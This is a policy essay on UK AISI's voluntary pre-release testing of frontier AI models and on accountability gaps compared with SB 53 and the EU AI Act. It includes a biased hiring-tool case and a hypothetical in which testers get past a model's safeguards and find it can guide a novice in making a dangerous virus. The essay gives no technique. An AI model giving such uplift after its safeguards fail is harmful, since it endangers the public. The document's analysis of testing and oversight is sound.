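Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the British technology department's annual report, write that UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Most of the details are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers fixed. Still, these cases show that testers without legal powers can achieve something. A company has good reasons to fix a flaw that could embarrass it, especially when the repair is cheap and does not delay a product.

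No developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because of a government's test result. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet in 2024 after both institutes had told it their findings, which included routine failures of the model's safeguards. The release was defensible because other models had the same weakness and this one was not much more capable. In 2026 there were stronger reasons for caution. Anthropic initially limited its Mythos model to a few partners, but that was the company's own decision. The US administration asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), but nobody has publicly linked the request to a particular government test.

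Testing's effects on policy are easier to see in Britain. UK AISI's directors used its measurements in their November letter to Burnham, who then called for international guardrails and announced a cabinet committee. The institute also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on advice about using AI for defence. No government has publicly identified a test result that led it to impose a binding duty on a frontier developer.

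More may have happened in private. UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation (Buckley, *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, 2024). In May 2024 Viscount Camrose told Parliament that the institute would publish its findings where appropriate, taking account of commercial secrets and national security (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A developer could therefore have postponed a model after a bad result without the public learning why.

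## Who is accountable when a government tests models but does not legislate?

Critics of the testing-first approach object that a government can learn about a danger without anyone having to answer for it. If a developer quietly postpones a model after a bad test result, the public is safer but cannot find out who made the decision or why. If the developer releases the model anyway, the public may never hear about the result.

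*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires, among other things, that an outside body can see what a company did. UK AISI can see some of this when companies cooperate, but it cannot impose consequences or make a company justify its decision.

Rost rates American regulation of AI medical devices as strong by this standard. Manufacturers submit evidence before they sell a device, and the FDA publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of faults and can withdraw authorisation. But most of the roughly 1,250 devices it has authorised do one narrow job, often reading scans, so its reviewers can judge them more easily than anyone can judge a frontier model.

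### Who decides, who can stop it, who explains and who pays?

The table applies four questions about accountability to British testing, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

| | Voluntary testing (UK) | Targeted statute (SB 53) | Comprehensive statute (EU AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who can stop it? | Nobody, though ministers can ask | No official, under this law | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
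| Who must explain the decision? | Nobody, though developers may choose to | Developers publish a safety plan and a report on each new frontier model | Developers answer to the AI Office, and employers to the people their AI affects |
| Who pays for harm? | Whoever is liable under existing law, often the company using the AI | Developers can owe penalties to the state; victims rely on other laws | Companies can owe fines; victims rely on other laws |

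The developer makes the first decision in all three cases. The difference is whether anyone can question or overrule it.

A targeted statute can be stricter than California's SB 53. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The bills in Congress that Hashim and colleagues describe would go further by letting the federal government block a dangerous model.

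None of the three approaches does much to compensate injured people. Fines may deter a company, but governments keep the money, and an injured person still has to sue under some other law. In October 2026 a Democrat in the US House of Representatives proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

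### Ms Smith's job application

An example from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology shows why accountability matters. A firm called Count Your Pennies rejected an applicant, Ms Smith, using a biased recruitment tool. It had bought the tool from a British company, Quantum Talent Technologies, which built it on a foreign model trained on biased employment records.

UK AISI would do almost nothing for Ms Smith, since the government has said the institute will not focus on bias. Even if the institute had tested the foreign model and found bias, it could only have told the developer. A published result might have warned Quantum Talent or helped Ms Smith's lawyer, but it would not have shown how the finished tool treated applicants, because Quantum Talent had built its own product on top of the model.

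Equality law would do much more. Ms Smith doesn't have to prove that the accountancy firm meant to discriminate. If she can show facts that suggest discrimination, the firm has to prove otherwise, and if she wins, an employment tribunal can award compensation with no upper limit.

But the fictional Ms Smith must first suspect discrimination. She was clearly suited to the job and pressed the recruiting manager for an answer, but most rejected applicants cannot see how the software treated everyone else. Her claim would also mostly penalise a firm that could not have fixed the model. The department acknowledged that organisations using AI may be badly placed to spot its risks, and worried that unfair liability could put businesses off adopting it.

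Courts may be able to hold the tool's maker responsible too. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant, Derek Mobley, to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software employers had used to screen him. The judge accepted that Workday might count as the employers' agent. A similar argument in Britain might help Ms Smith sue Quantum Talent, but the foreign developer would be less directly involved.

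Count Your Pennies could also try to recover its losses from Quantum Talent, and Quantum Talent from the developer, but their contracts might prevent it. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) found that large developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to customers, who are often less powerful and less able to prevent the harm. The committee of MPs and peers wanted an AI bill and a new regulator. It also recommended due diligence duties for both developers and organisations that use AI, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026). Such a duty might have made the foreign developer check its employment records for bias before training on them.

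If Ms Smith had applied for a job in Dublin, the recruitment tool would count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, though the EU has postponed its rules on recruitment software until December 2027. Under those rules, Quantum Talent would have to examine its data for bias and design the tool so that people could oversee it. The accountancy firm would have to tell Ms Smith that it was using the tool. She could ask the firm to explain the tool's part in its decision, and complain to a national authority. These rules would make it easier for her to discover the discrimination, and might prevent it.

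Even then, most of the responsibility would fall on Quantum Talent. The foreign developer would have to give Quantum Talent documentation on what the model could and could not do, but the duty to examine data for bias applies to high-risk systems, not to every general-purpose model. The Act also does not provide compensation. The Commission proposed a separate law in 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI but withdrew it in 2025, so Ms Smith would still have to seek compensation under equality law.

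### A dangerous result two weeks before release

Suppose a developer gives UK AISI a model two weeks before release. The testers get past the model's safeguards and find that it can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a dangerous virus. The developer accepts the result but thinks its monitoring would catch anyone who tried this. It also knows that a rival is about to release a similar model.

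In Britain the testers would suggest better safeguards, and the company might well adopt them, as companies have done before. UK AISI could also tell ministers, who could call the company's chief executive or ask the US government for help. If the company still refused to wait, it could release the model on schedule. The testers could publish a warning, but criminals might then learn of the weakness, and the institute might lose access to the next model.

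If somebody then used the model in an attack, the company could truthfully say that it had let the government test the model. Ministers could truthfully say that they had no power to stop the release, and UK AISI that the release was never its decision.

Under SB 53, the outcome would depend on the developer's own safety plan. If the company had promised not to release a model like this without stronger safeguards, California's attorney general could sue it for up to $1 million, which is not much for a frontier developer. If the plan allowed the release, the company would not have broken it. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have banned the release if the remaining risk was unreasonable, but a court would probably have ruled on that only after the release.

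Developers covered by EU law must reduce serious risks even if their own plans don't require it, and the Commission could order changes or restrict the release. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. But UK AISI has no duty to share its findings with the EU, and two weeks is a short time for a small evaluation unit to repeat the tests and defend its conclusion against the company's lawyers.

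A power to stop a release has to work quickly, sometimes before anyone is sure of the facts. The government could make mistakes, since a test of an unfinished model can mislead, as the 2024 tests of o1 showed. A law could limit the damage by allowing only a short pause at first, perhaps 30 days, requiring better evidence to extend it, and letting the company appeal to a court. A pause would still cost the developer money, but far less than a permanent ban based on one bad test.

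For open models, the government would have to use such a power before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

### Can a tester stay independent of the companies it tests?

A tester that needs a company's permission has a reason not to embarrass that company. UK AISI has still published some unflattering results, but it did not name the companies in its first published tests. The US government's request in September 2026 to withhold models from the institute also showed that a developer's goodwill may not be enough to secure access if its own government objects.

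Some developers now say they want a law. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) called for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. That makes it harder to argue that every developer would abandon a country that required such tests, though Microsoft did not promise to keep its products in Britain whatever Parliament did. The company also wanted governments to keep authority over the requirements but build on standards the industry was already developing. This would save time, but companies that help design a test can make it easier to pass.

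Critics call the broader danger regulatory capture, which can happen without corruption. Officials who rely on a few companies for information, and hire from the same small group of experts, may come to share the companies' assumptions. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned in 2024 of this "inadvertent" kind of capture and of "groupthink", according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had warned of a possible conflict of interest in letting private companies define the frontier.

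In September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government had assessed it. The appointment shows how closely connected the government and the leading companies had become, but it is not evidence that UK AISI favoured Anthropic, because ARIA does not regulate AI developers or run the institute.

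Supporters of testing first can reply that a body without enforcement powers can more easily stay independent. A company gains little by lobbying a tester that cannot fine it, and its engineers may discuss problems more openly with a tester that cannot punish them. Britain investigates air accidents on this principle. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch looks for the causes of crashes so that others can prevent future ones, and leaves enforcement to the Civil Aviation Authority.

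But the accident investigators have a legal right to examine the wreckage and collect evidence without an airline's permission. The comparison is therefore a good argument for giving UK AISI a right to see models without turning it into an enforcer. Another body could decide what to do about its findings.

### Unpublished results and unintended approval

UK AISI's critics complain that outsiders cannot judge its unpublished test results. But some findings about weapons are too dangerous to publish, and companies might share less with the institute if they expected their trade secrets to become public.

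Neither reason justifies keeping everything secret. The institute could say which model it tested, how long it had, and whether the developer had rejected any of its main recommendations, without explaining how to exploit the weakness. Ministers could report findings too sensitive to publish in this way to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose MPs and peers already examine the secret work of the intelligence agencies. Ministers and UK AISI would then have to explain themselves to somebody outside the government, although the developer would still face no penalty.

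Another problem is that customers who learn a model was tested may take this as a sign that it is safe. UK AISI has always said that it does not certify models, but people who read a company's launch announcement are unlikely to have read the institute's founding paper. The government could ask companies to repeat the disclaimer whenever they mention a test, which would cost almost nothing.

A larger role in the industry may make it harder for UK AISI to avoid appearing to approve products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute help set requirements for private firms that check AI systems, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. They expect certification to serve as a mark of quality. The certificate would apply to the firm, not the AI model it checks, but a customer could easily confuse the two. The institute would also help decide what counts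 as an adequate check, which is closer to a regulator's job than running tests is.

Another reply to the critics is that existing law still applies, so courts and regulators can act against companies that discriminate or mislead their customers even if Parliament passes no AI bill. This is true, and Ms Smith would be much worse off without equality law. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing legal landscape "patchy and confused". The reply is weaker still for the dangerous virus, because courts usually act after the harm, and even a rich company might be unable to compensate the victims of a pandemic.

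### Ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up these problems in October 2026. At its first hearing, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees said they had left over safety concerns, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). UK AISI and senior officials also gave evidence. Liam Byrne, the committee's Labour chair, said afterwards that companies must not be free to release dangers they could not control.

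The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and these gaps fit the four questions about accountability fairly well. The committee, whose members include Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, published its first report on 18 November.

| Question | Gaps the committee found |
|---|---|
| Who decides on release, and on what evidence? | No definition of acceptable harms and risks; no legal power to get access to models; no independent check of companies' safety claims; no required evidence of safety before release |
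| Who can stop it? | No power to restrict or halt deployment; too little control over training, containment and companies' internal use of models; weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
| Who must explain? | No compulsory incident reports; too little protection for whistleblowers |
| Who pays? | Inadequate rules on liability and compensation |

The committee made recommendations on every gap, including access to models and the power to halt deployment. It praised UK AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise and wanted the government to protect its access to talent and its cooperation with companies. But it stressed that the institute "is not a regulator" and pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In the case of the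 dangerous virus, the problem would be the lack of guaranteed action after such a disagreement.

The MPs thought that the government should decide which risks society accepts, with advice from researchers, and answer to Parliament for those decisions. This division of labour is sensible because testers can say how much a model helps a novice make a virus, but have no special authority to decide how much help is acceptable.

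A right of access would be easier to write into law than a power to halt a release, because ministers would not need to know what a safe test result looks like. The power to halt a release depends more on a definition of unacceptable risk, which is the first gap in the committee's list. Without that definition, a minister would have no standard for using the power, and a company would not know how to avoid having its release halted.

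Both powers would also be limited abroad. The committee noted that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies, which are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could stop a company from selling a model to British customers, but could not easily stop it from training or using that model in Texas.

The committee proposed combining five measures rather than relying on one law: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. Together these would come closer to comprehensive regulation than anything Labour had promised in 2024. This breadth is reasonable because Ms Smith and the victims of a bioweapon need different protections. But the government has already delayed a simple testing duty by tying it to copyright, and it could delay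 it again if it waits to agree on all five measures.

### Reynolds's answer

The government had not published a formal response to the committee by early December 2026. It normally has two months to reply, which would give it until mid-January.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave an informal answer in his BBC interview on 6 December, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). He was right, and the committee had already warned that no single approach would be enough and asked for international action as well. A law can still be worth passing even if it only settles who must explain a release and who may pause one.

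His other objection, that Britain might lose access to frontier models, is a better reason to be cautious about compulsory tests and a power to halt releases. It applies much less to some of the committee's other concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all employ people in London, and Parliament could protect employees who report a danger without requiring any company to hand over a model. Parliament could also clarify when a British business that buys a biased tool can recover its losses from the British company that sold it.
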